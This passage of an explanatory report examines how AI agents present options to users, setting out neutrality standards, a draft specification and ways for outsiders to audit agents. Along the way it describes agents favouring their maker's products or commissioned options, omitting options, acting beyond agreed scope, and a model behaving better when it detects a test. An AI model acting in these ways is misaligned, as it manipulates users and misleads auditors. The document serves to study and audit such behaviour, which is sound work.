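The rule against exploiting biases is harder to apply to defaults, because they work partly through inertia. A strict reading would forbid almost any default that the user hasn't thought about. A more workable reading is that the agent may not use inertia to get users to accept something they would refuse if informed, which makes the rule depend on fidelity.

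According to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), Microsoft's 37-page draft code aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. Human control doesn't guarantee that options are presented impartially, because a model could stop the moment a user told it to and still list its maker's products first.

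An agent can also be biased without having an agenda. Some coding agents favoured their maker's tools, apparently in part because of a list of skills that nobody wrote as advertising. A test that moves a commission from one option to another would not reveal this kind of bias.

### How the standards conflict

Suppose a user has said that price matters most, the £27 offer has the same speed as the current contract, and the user is home on Tuesdays anyway. Renewing at £38 is plainly worse for this user. A message that gives both options the same space and the same number of advantages is symmetrical, but it suggests they are about equally good, and a user in a hurry might pick renewal.

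As a rough calculation, suppose that 90 of 100 users in this position would switch if they compared the offers properly, but 40 of the 100 don't read closely. If the message treats the options equally and those 40 pick at random, about 20 of them end up with the option they would have rejected. If the message recommends switching and all 40 follow it, about 4 do.

Those 4 might be badly affected, for example if they can't be offline on the day of the switch. Recommending the switch still does less harm than equal treatment if

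m × R > (1 − m) × S

Here m is the share of users who would switch if informed, R is the loss to someone who wanted to switch but renewed, and S is the loss to someone who wanted to renew but switched. R is £132 a year. If m is 90%, the recommendation is better unless an unwanted switch costs more than £1,188. If m is 60%, the limit falls to £198, and equal treatment becomes more reasonable. The share of careless readers affects how much harm the choice of message can do, but not which message is better.

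This conflict is almost entirely about how prominent to make each option. Fidelity gives the agent a reason to put the better option first and explain why, but rarely a reason to make the other option harder to choose. The agent can recommend switching and still accept "renew" as a complete answer. That helps the 90% who want to switch, and the others only have to reply with one word.

OpenAI's 2025 text gave similar guidance on matters of opinion. The model was supposed to give each view attention in proportion to its support and evidence, and to avoid "false neutrality" where there was no valid opposing view. A comparable case is a contract that costs much more than the alternatives and has no compensating advantage.

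Equal treatment of the listed options can also hide bias in which options are listed. A broadband company's agent, for example, could present two of the company's plans with equally prominent buttons and equal detail but never mention a competitor's plans.

Invariance conflicts with fidelity whenever a good ranking helps people. If putting the best match first leads more users to choose it, the order affects the outcome, and most of those users are better off. Shuffling the list would make the agent more neutral in this sense but less useful.

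Even fidelity and freedom from an agenda can conflict, because an agent that tries to give people what they would want on reflection has an aim, and it must get its idea of what they want from some source. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told the model to assume that users have a weak preference for things like truth, kindness and self-actualisation, unless there was evidence otherwise. OpenAI has also said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue on their own. The model therefore still has an idea of what is good, but OpenAI limits how far it may act on that idea.

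### Whether good intentions are enough

Koralus objects to steering people, even when it is done well. He distinguishes agency, the ability to act effectively, from autonomy, which he describes as owning one's judgments. People who refuse AI help may become overwhelmed by decisions and lose agency, while those who accept it may gradually let a system that arranges their choices set their priorities, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He thinks this threatens autonomy even if every suggestion is well meant.

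One of Koralus's reasons is accountability. People can discuss and object to a warning label because everyone sees the same one, but if an AI system nudges each person differently, they have no shared experience to complain about. He expects a general notice that the system may contain nudges to give people about as much control as a cookie banner does.

Another reason is learning. He compares good social arrangements to science and markets, where many people try things, see the results and adjust. A nudge depends on somebody's model of how the world works. If that model shapes most of the decisions people face, they have fewer chances to discover that it is wrong. His example is pension defaults that put many people into index funds. The default may be right for most of them today, but it could distort the market or become a poor choice as the economy changes, and the people in it will have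 had little practice deciding for themselves.

His deepest objection is that people partly discover their values by making decisions. An agent that narrows the options also influences what the user comes to value, including whether they want to keep using the agent. This is a serious problem for fidelity because "what the informed user would choose" may not exist until the user has chosen.

Koralus would prefer AI systems that work more like Socrates, asking questions that help people examine their views. This is clearly better for some decisions. If someone asks an agent which of two job offers to accept, it would probably help them more by asking what they liked about their last job than by ranking the offers.

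But Sunstein argued in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that forcing a choice on people who would rather leave it to someone else can itself be paternalistic. A user who tells an agent to sort out the broadband has decided not to spend time on it, and an agent that asks them to reflect on what they want from an internet connection overrides that decision. Koralus partly agrees. He accepts that too many choices can paralyse people, that defaults don't inherently undermine autonomy, and that requiring an answer could seem coercive.

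Active choice sometimes works well. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported in 2009 on a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in. The researchers concluded that requiring a decision is best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things. When most people want the same thing, a good default gives it to them with less effort.

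That seems roughly right for agents too. The argument about discovering one's values applies strongly to jobs, schools and where to live, and hardly at all to printer paper. The argument about accountability covers even small purchases, because there are so many of them. If the agents in millions of homes all slightly favoured the existing provider, new companies would struggle to win customers and prices could rise, although no single user would have much to complain about. Requiring that somebody other than the agent's maker can check which options it favours would prevent this with less effort than letting users choose everything themselves.

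### A draft specification

The standards conflict, so an agent needs to know which one takes priority. The proposed specification below, which no regulator or developer has adopted, ranks them by how much is at stake. Its amounts are starting points that a user could change.

| Stakes | Which decisions | Which standard governs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The step costs less than £20 and the user can fully undo it | Fidelity |
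| Medium | Everything between low and high | Fidelity for prominence, symmetry for effort |
| High | The step is irreversible, commits the user for more than a year or to more than £1,000, or seriously affects someone else | Symmetry and invariance |

Freedom from an agenda applies at every level. The rules for all decisions are:

1. The agent's order, wording and recommendation stay the same if a commission moves from one option to another.
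2. If the company running the agent limits which options it may mention, the agent tells the user so.
3. Every request for a decision states what will happen if the user does not answer.

For low-stakes decisions:

4. The agent takes the option that best fits the user's instructions and past choices, without asking first.
5. It reports what it chose and the price, and one short reply from the user is enough to undo it.

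For medium-stakes decisions:

6. One short reply is enough to choose any option, including none of them.
7. The agent may put one option first and recommend it, if it gives its reason and the option's main drawback.
8. The agent does not treat silence as agreement.

For high-stakes decisions, rules 6 and 8 still apply, and:

9. The agent gives the same kinds of facts about every option, and recommends one only if the user asks.
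10. Reversing the order of the options changes the share of users who choose each one by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

A one-year internet contract is a medium-stakes decision. The agent could write: "I'd switch. It's £27 a month instead of £38 for the same speed, but an engineer has to visit. Reply 'switch', 'renew' or 'cancel'. If you don't reply, your provider will renew at £38 when the contract ends." The better option is more prominent, but the user can choose any of the three with a one-word reply. A two-year contract would be a high-stakes decision, and the agent would set out the price, length and installation for each option without saying which it preferred.

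The case for Rule 9 is that a wrong recommendation does the most damage when a decision is important, and that informed people are more likely to disagree about a house than about a brand of oat milk. People also want advice most when a decision is important, but they can still get the recommendation by asking for it once they have seen the facts. The experiment with meal ingredients gives some support for making them ask.

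Any fixed limit also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The limit should therefore apply to the total of related payments. Otherwise, an agent could present a subscription that costs £228 a year as twelve low-stakes purchases of £19.

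## How an outsider could audit an agent's presentation of options

If a company promises that its agent's recommendations won't change when a commission moves from one option to another, users can't check this themselves, but a regulator, a university team or a consumer group could. They can't learn much from one message, because the agent may word the next one differently. They have to give the agent the same task many times, changing only one thing, such as which option pays the commission, and compare the results.

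The table lists seven tests. The first three are swap tests, which change only the order, label or default status of the options and measure how much the outcome changes. The table's thresholds are only starting points, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Test | Input | Measure | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order swap | The same options in reverse order | Share choosing each option | A share moves by more than 5 points |
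| Label swap | The same options, with a label such as "smart choice" moved | Share choosing each option | A share moves by more than 5 points |
| Default swap | The same question, with a different option as the default | Share choosing each option | Most people with a consistent choice prefer another option to the agent's usual default |
| Sponsor pair | The same request, with the commission moved or removed | What the agent recommends, omits and discloses | A recommendation rate moves by more than 2 points |
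| Step count | Attempts to accept, refuse and undo | Replies, clicks and minutes | Refusing or undoing takes more than accepting |
| Log check | The agreed scope and a full record of actions | Actions outside the scope | Any of these costs money or is irreversible |
| Later question | Users asked again a month later, with no default | Share who would change their choice | It is over 5 points higher among users who took the default than among those who rejected it |

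The default swap has a different kind of threshold because defaults usually move choices by far more than five points. A five-point limit would fail most defaults, including good ones.

### Swapping what the agent reads and what the user reads

An agent reads the options on a web page and then lists them for the user. The order on the page can influence the agent, and the order in the agent's list can influence the user, so an auditor needs to test both.

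The auditor tests the agent by altering the page before the agent sees it. Cherep and colleagues did this with software that sat between the agent and the shop. They tested each of 50 pairs of products with no label, with a label on the first product, and with a label on the second. With ten different labels, that made 1,500 set-ups. The version without a label shows what the agent would have picked anyway. The method can work without the shop's cooperation. *SusBench* (2025) used a browser extension to add manipulative features to live pages on 55 shopping sites.

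Default swaps need a similar baseline. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that a default had a stronger effect when it conflicted with the model's own first choice, so a test that preselects the model's favourite will underestimate the effect. The researchers could read each model's probabilities directly, but if a company doesn't reveal these, an outsider has to estimate them by running the same request many times.

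To test how users respond to different presentations of their options, an auditor has to change the agent's message before the user reads it. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes Powermeter, a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing search results and measured the effect on clicks. Volunteers could install a similar extension that changes an agent's messages.

Reversing the order of a chat message is harder, though, because its sentences refer to one another. If "The other offer is cheaper" ends up at the top, the user won't know what it is cheaper than. Auditors could have the agent fill in a short form for each option, then arrange the forms with their own software. That would test the order properly but leave out much of the agent's wording.

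### Moving the commission

In a sponsor test, the auditor runs each request separately with no commission, with a commission on renewing, and with a commission on switching, keeping the prices, web pages and notes in the agent's memory the same. The results may vary less than in a test of option order, because a commission gives the user no reason to prefer an option.

An outsider usually can't run the sponsor test alone, because any instruction about commissions is probably in a private system prompt. Private system prompts also limited *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models for manipulative behaviour but couldn't systematically test the chatbot products that people use. The company would have to run the sponsor test itself or let a regulator do it. Without special access, an outsider could still compare the agent's recommendations before and after the company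 signs up a sponsor, but prices or the model may change at the same time.

DarkBench has 660 prompts in six categories, and three of the tested models also judged the replies. On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour their prompt tested for, with rates ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The category closest to a sponsor test was favouring the developer's own products. Models did this in 29% of replies on average, but the rate was 64% for GPT-4 and 1% for Mistral 7B.

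These rates don't show how often people encounter manipulation in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke it. They also collected only one reply to each prompt, and the models are now old. None of the six categories covers defaults, the order of options or how much effort it takes to refuse.

The choice of judge also affects the results. Google's Gemini model rated brand bias in its own model family more leniently than the other two judges did. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking the judge factual questions, such as whether a message mentions cancelling, rather than whether the message is manipulative.

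### What varying the default reveals

Swapping the default can show what people prefer as well as how strongly the default affects them. *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows how to do this even when each person chooses only once.

Suppose the agent asks a random half of its users "Shall I switch you?" and the other half "Shall I renew?" Call switching A and renewing B. When A is the default, 80% choose A. When B is the default, 45% choose A. Then:

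want A either way = 45%

want B either way = 100% − 80% = 20%

follow the default = 80% − 45% = 35%

The 45% had to reject a default to get A, so they presumably want it. The same goes for the 20% who rejected A. Because the halves are random, each of these groups should make up about the same share of all users. Together, 65% of users have a consistent choice, and among them:

share who prefer A = 45 / (45 + 20) ≈ 69%

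An agent that normally makes switching the default would therefore pass the test, and one that makes renewal the default would fail. Averaging the two results would give 62.5%, which is too low. In their 2018 working paper of the same title, Goldin and Reck explain that splitting people evenly between two versions of a question pulls the average towards 50%.

The method depends on four assumptions:

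1. The default doesn't change what people want. This fails if users take the default as advice and come to prefer the option because of it.
2. Chance alone decides who gets which default.
3. People who would choose the same option under both defaults really prefer it. This fails if both messages leave out the same fact, such as a £40 connection fee.
4. Nobody chooses against the default merely because it is the default.

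The last assumption is the easiest to doubt with an agent, because some users may distrust the agent enough to do the opposite of whatever it suggests. Suppose 5% of users do this. They are counted in both the 45% and the 20%, so only 40% want A either way and 15% want B. The share who prefer A is then 40 out of 55, or 73%. Users like these make any majority the method finds look smaller than it is, so the 69% is a minimum if the other assumptions hold.

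### What the people who follow the default want

The calculation doesn't show what the 35% of users who follow the default prefer. The share of all users who want A could be anywhere from 45% to 80%, depending on how many of that 35% want it.

Assuming that 69% of the people who follow the default also prefer A would be risky. Some follow it because they are busy or have little experience with contracts, and they may want different things from people who compare offers. Others follow it because they find the two options about equally good and have no reason to reject either. A user who would save £132 and is home on Tuesdays, by contrast, has a good reason to answer "switch".

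Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship in pension data between employees' preferences about enrolling and how sensitive they were to the default. Employees likely to leave the firm within two years were especially likely to prefer not to enrol.

One solution is to compare similar people. If the auditor knows each user's income and age, it can group users by these traits, estimate preferences separately for each group, and assume that the followers in a group want the same things as the others in it. This only works if the auditor has recorded the differences that affect what people want.

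The auditor could also change how easily people follow the default, without changing what they want. For example, the auditor could give a random group of users a week to answer instead of an hour. Suppose 74% of this group choose A when it is the default and 54% when it isn't. Now only 20% follow the default. The extra time has revealed the preferences of another 15% of users, 60% of whom want A, compared with 69% of those who already had a consistent choice. If the remaining 20% also split 60/40, 66% of all users want A.

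### How many people a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect whether reversing the order changes the share of users who switch by five points, from 47.5% to 52.5%. A standard formula gives the number of users needed for each version:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and d is the difference between them. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. The result is about 1,570 users per version, or 3,140 in total. Detecting a ten-point shift takes about 390 users per version.

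A company could pass a test like this by including too few users, because a small test rarely detects a shift. A better rule would require evidence that the shift is smaller than five percentage points. If the order makes no difference, providing that evidence takes about 1,700 users per version.

Tests on the agent alone take less effort, since the auditor can give it the same request twice. If moving the commission to another option changes the recommendation in a tenth of the pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a net shift of five percentage points, and about 1,960 to detect one of two points. The pairs should cover different requests from different kinds of users, because running one request 1,960 times would only show how the agent handles that request.

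### Asking people again later

Browser choice screens are probably the best-tested example of letting people choose their own default. People pick a browser on the screen instead of being given the one that came with the device.

In *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023), Akesson, Luca and colleagues had 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated phone or computer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, commissioned the study and employed two of its authors. The researchers put the browsers in random order, which kept any one browser from always having the advantage but didn't remove the effect of position. When moved from first to fourth place, Chrome lost 7 percentage points and the device's own browser lost 6, more than a third of its share. Even this carefully designed screen would therefore fail a five-point order test.

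Timing also mattered. When the screen appeared during set-up, 11% of people chose the device's own browser, compared with 19% when they had to click on that browser before seeing the screen. An agent that asks "Do you want to compare other providers?" after it has opened the renewal page may similarly lead more people to stay with their current provider.

The researchers also asked people whether they expected to have the same browser six months later. Of those who had picked their browser, 98% said yes, compared with 49% of those given a preset one. People who saw the screen only after clicking on the device's browser were about twice as likely to expect to switch as the others who had picked. But everyone was predicting their own behaviour on a device that didn't exist, and people tend to defend a choice they have just made.

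An auditor should therefore return later and ask people about a choice they actually made, because a count of those who kept an option can include people who don't prefer it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 2,354 people that offered one group $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days. Most of the Google users accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing two months later. Of the people who kept Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

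Preferences can also change with experience. Another group of Google users accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose again without being paid. A third of them kept Bing, whereas 1.2% of Google users switched when the researchers simply asked them to choose. Similarly, a user who is happy with a new broadband provider after a month may not have wanted it beforehand. A good answer to the later question therefore doesn't prove that the agent understood the user's wishes.

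Users can easily answer "yes" to "Would you choose the same again?" An auditor would do better to show them the options with current prices and no default, and offer to make any change for free. Some users will always regret their choice, so the test compares those who took the default with those who rejected it.

An audit can also end too early to measure the full effect of how options are presented. The European Union has required browser choice screens on phones since March 2024. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. On iPhones, the screens raised Firefox use by about 12% in the first month and by 113% from the fifteenth month onwards. On Android, they had no clear effect at first but eventually raised it by 12%. The researchers attribute the difference between the platforms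 to Apple showing the screen to existing users, while Android showed it mainly on new devices.

Mozilla provided the data and employed two of these authors too. The figures cover only Firefox, so they can't show which browsers people left or whether they were happier afterwards. The large rise on iPhones is consistent with the finding that 1.2% switched to Bing, because a small browser can double its users while most people keep their current browser.

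### Counting the steps

Governments already run sludge audits of their own services, in which staff record the time, cost and effort each step takes. The Australian state of New South Wales has carried out more than 110, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*. After one of them, the state's heritage agency cut the time it needs to handle local council referrals by 41 hours. Ten teams also audited their complaint processes together, so that staff in slow services could learn from those in fast ones. A consumer group could compare ten companies' agents in the same way by asking each to cancel a subscription.

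An extra step can save the user time. The NSW Government's *Sludge Academy paves the way to better government services* describes how the state's education authority added a question to its application form for new teachers to prevent a common mistake, which now saves applicants more than a day. An auditor who only counted questions would have marked the new form down. The time until the user has what they asked for is a better measure, although an agent can make declining an option unpleasant even when it is quick. The OECD's *Fixing frictions*, which covers audits by 16 governments, also counts psychological burdens such as stress and the effort of comparing unclear options.

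It helps if the auditor doesn't know the service. The heritage agency had reached its target of issuing 90% of permits on time when an employee from another team tried to nominate something for the state's heritage register and found it nearly impossible. Sludge audits also rely on agencies that want to find their own problems, and a company that earns money when customers give up has less reason to look for them.

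### Checking what the agent did

To check the log, the auditor needs the scope the user agreed to and a record of every action with its time, cost and recipient. The software around the model should write this record, because the model's own summary may leave things out. If 300 randomly chosen tasks contain no action outside the scope, the auditor can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 100 tasks contain such an action.

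The log should also list the options the agent found. If the £27 offer is in the log but not in the message, the agent left it out, which swap tests can't detect.

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues built a working version of such a check for *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). In their example, a user allows an assistant to read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds one tool that sends emails and another that tracks the user's behaviour. The software compares each use of a tool with a dated record of what the user agreed to, and blocks both new tools until the user approves them.

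The same researchers audited the opt-outs that AI companies offer. In October 2026, they read the public documents for 30 assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies and found 788 controls (settings and actions that let people limit something). Only 14 of 29 products let people refuse the sale or sharing of data for advertising, and only 6 of 30 let them refuse to have staff read their conversations. The documents gave the default for 40% of the controls, so for most of them, a user who reads everything still can't tell what happens if they do nothing.

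Some controls also did less than their names suggest. Google kept Gemini's "temporary" chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic kept Claude's "incognito" chats for 30 days.

This audit covered what companies write, not whether the controls work. The two can differ greatly, as they did on the websites that kept tracking visitors who had rejected cookies. Kochar and colleagues note that a system can respect every privacy setting and still undermine its user's autonomy with leading replies, so an audit of opt-outs can't replace a swap test.

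### Where the tests can go wrong

A personalised agent can pass a swap test on average but fail it for particular groups. Suppose putting renewal first raises renewals by ten points among older users and lowers them by ten points among an equal number of younger ones. The average shift is zero, so the auditor has to test each group separately, and needs about 1,570 users per version in each group to detect a five-point shift. Test accounts that differ in one detail, such as the salary in an email, are much cheaper. But a new account lacks the years of saved notes that may account for most of the personalisation.

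In a long conversation, an agent can influence the user's decision before it presents the final list of options. By the time it asks "Shall I renew?", it may have mentioned the engineer's visit in four earlier messages. Reversing the list might then have no effect, because the user has already decided. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), researchers planted five manipulative messages at fixed points in each conversation and recorded a decision after each one. They also included neutral decisions so that participants wouldn't connect every choice with a trick. An auditor could use this method to find out when users change their minds, but it only measures tricks that researchers already know, and an agent might use others.

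Companies also change their agents often, and a pass applies to only one combination of model, system prompt and tools. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that rewording a single sentence could reverse a model's response to a default. Companies could rerun the automated tests after every update, which might take a few hours. Tests with people are much slower, and if the effect of a change takes 15 months to appear, as it did with Firefox, the agent under test may no longer exist by then.

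A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users, so auditors should compare their test runs with logs from ordinary use.

Random defaults can also harm the people who get them. Suppose a test assigns 1,570 users to renewal by default and 35% of them follow the default. If everyone who followed it would have been better off switching, about 550 people lose £132 a year each, or roughly £73,000 a year in total. But a company that sets one untested default for everyone could harm many more people in the same way.

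To keep the risk small, the auditor should randomise only between options a sensible person might choose, leave out decisions users can't reverse, and pay back any losses. Users should also agree to take part, as the participants did in the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Asking for consent makes the results a little less realistic, since people who know about a test may read more carefully. The auditor should also reset the defaults at the end, because many of the people in the search experiment who were still using Bing after two months had forgotten to switch back.

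### Who could demand the logs

Users have the simplest claim to an agent's logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which should include much of what an agent did on their behalf. A consumer group could ask a few thousand members to request their logs and share them with the group. The logs probably wouldn't contain the system prompt or the commission rates, which companies would want to protect as trade secrets.

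Regulators can get more information than other outsiders. The European Commission can demand data and explanations of algorithms when it enforces the Digital Markets Act, the law behind the browser choice screens. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can require the largest digital companies to carry out tests. These powers apply mainly to companies that the authorities have already singled out for their size and market position. In the United States, the FTC can order almost any company to supply information, even for a general industry study in which it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law.

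Independent researchers are in the weakest position to audit an agent. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms and search engines, but a personal agent may be neither. The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an agent that buys broadband is unlikely to be one. Most researchers will therefore depend on volunteers, test accounts or the company's goodwill.

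Privacy also limits what a company should keep. Kochar and colleagues argue that an agent's record of its actions should exist only as long as the task requires it. An auditor who arrives three months after the task would then have no record to check. The company could instead give each user a full copy when the task ends and delete its own, so that the user decides whether an auditor sees it. Regulators would still need the system prompt and the sponsorship terms from the company. Neither contains personal data about users, so privacy is no reason to withhold them.
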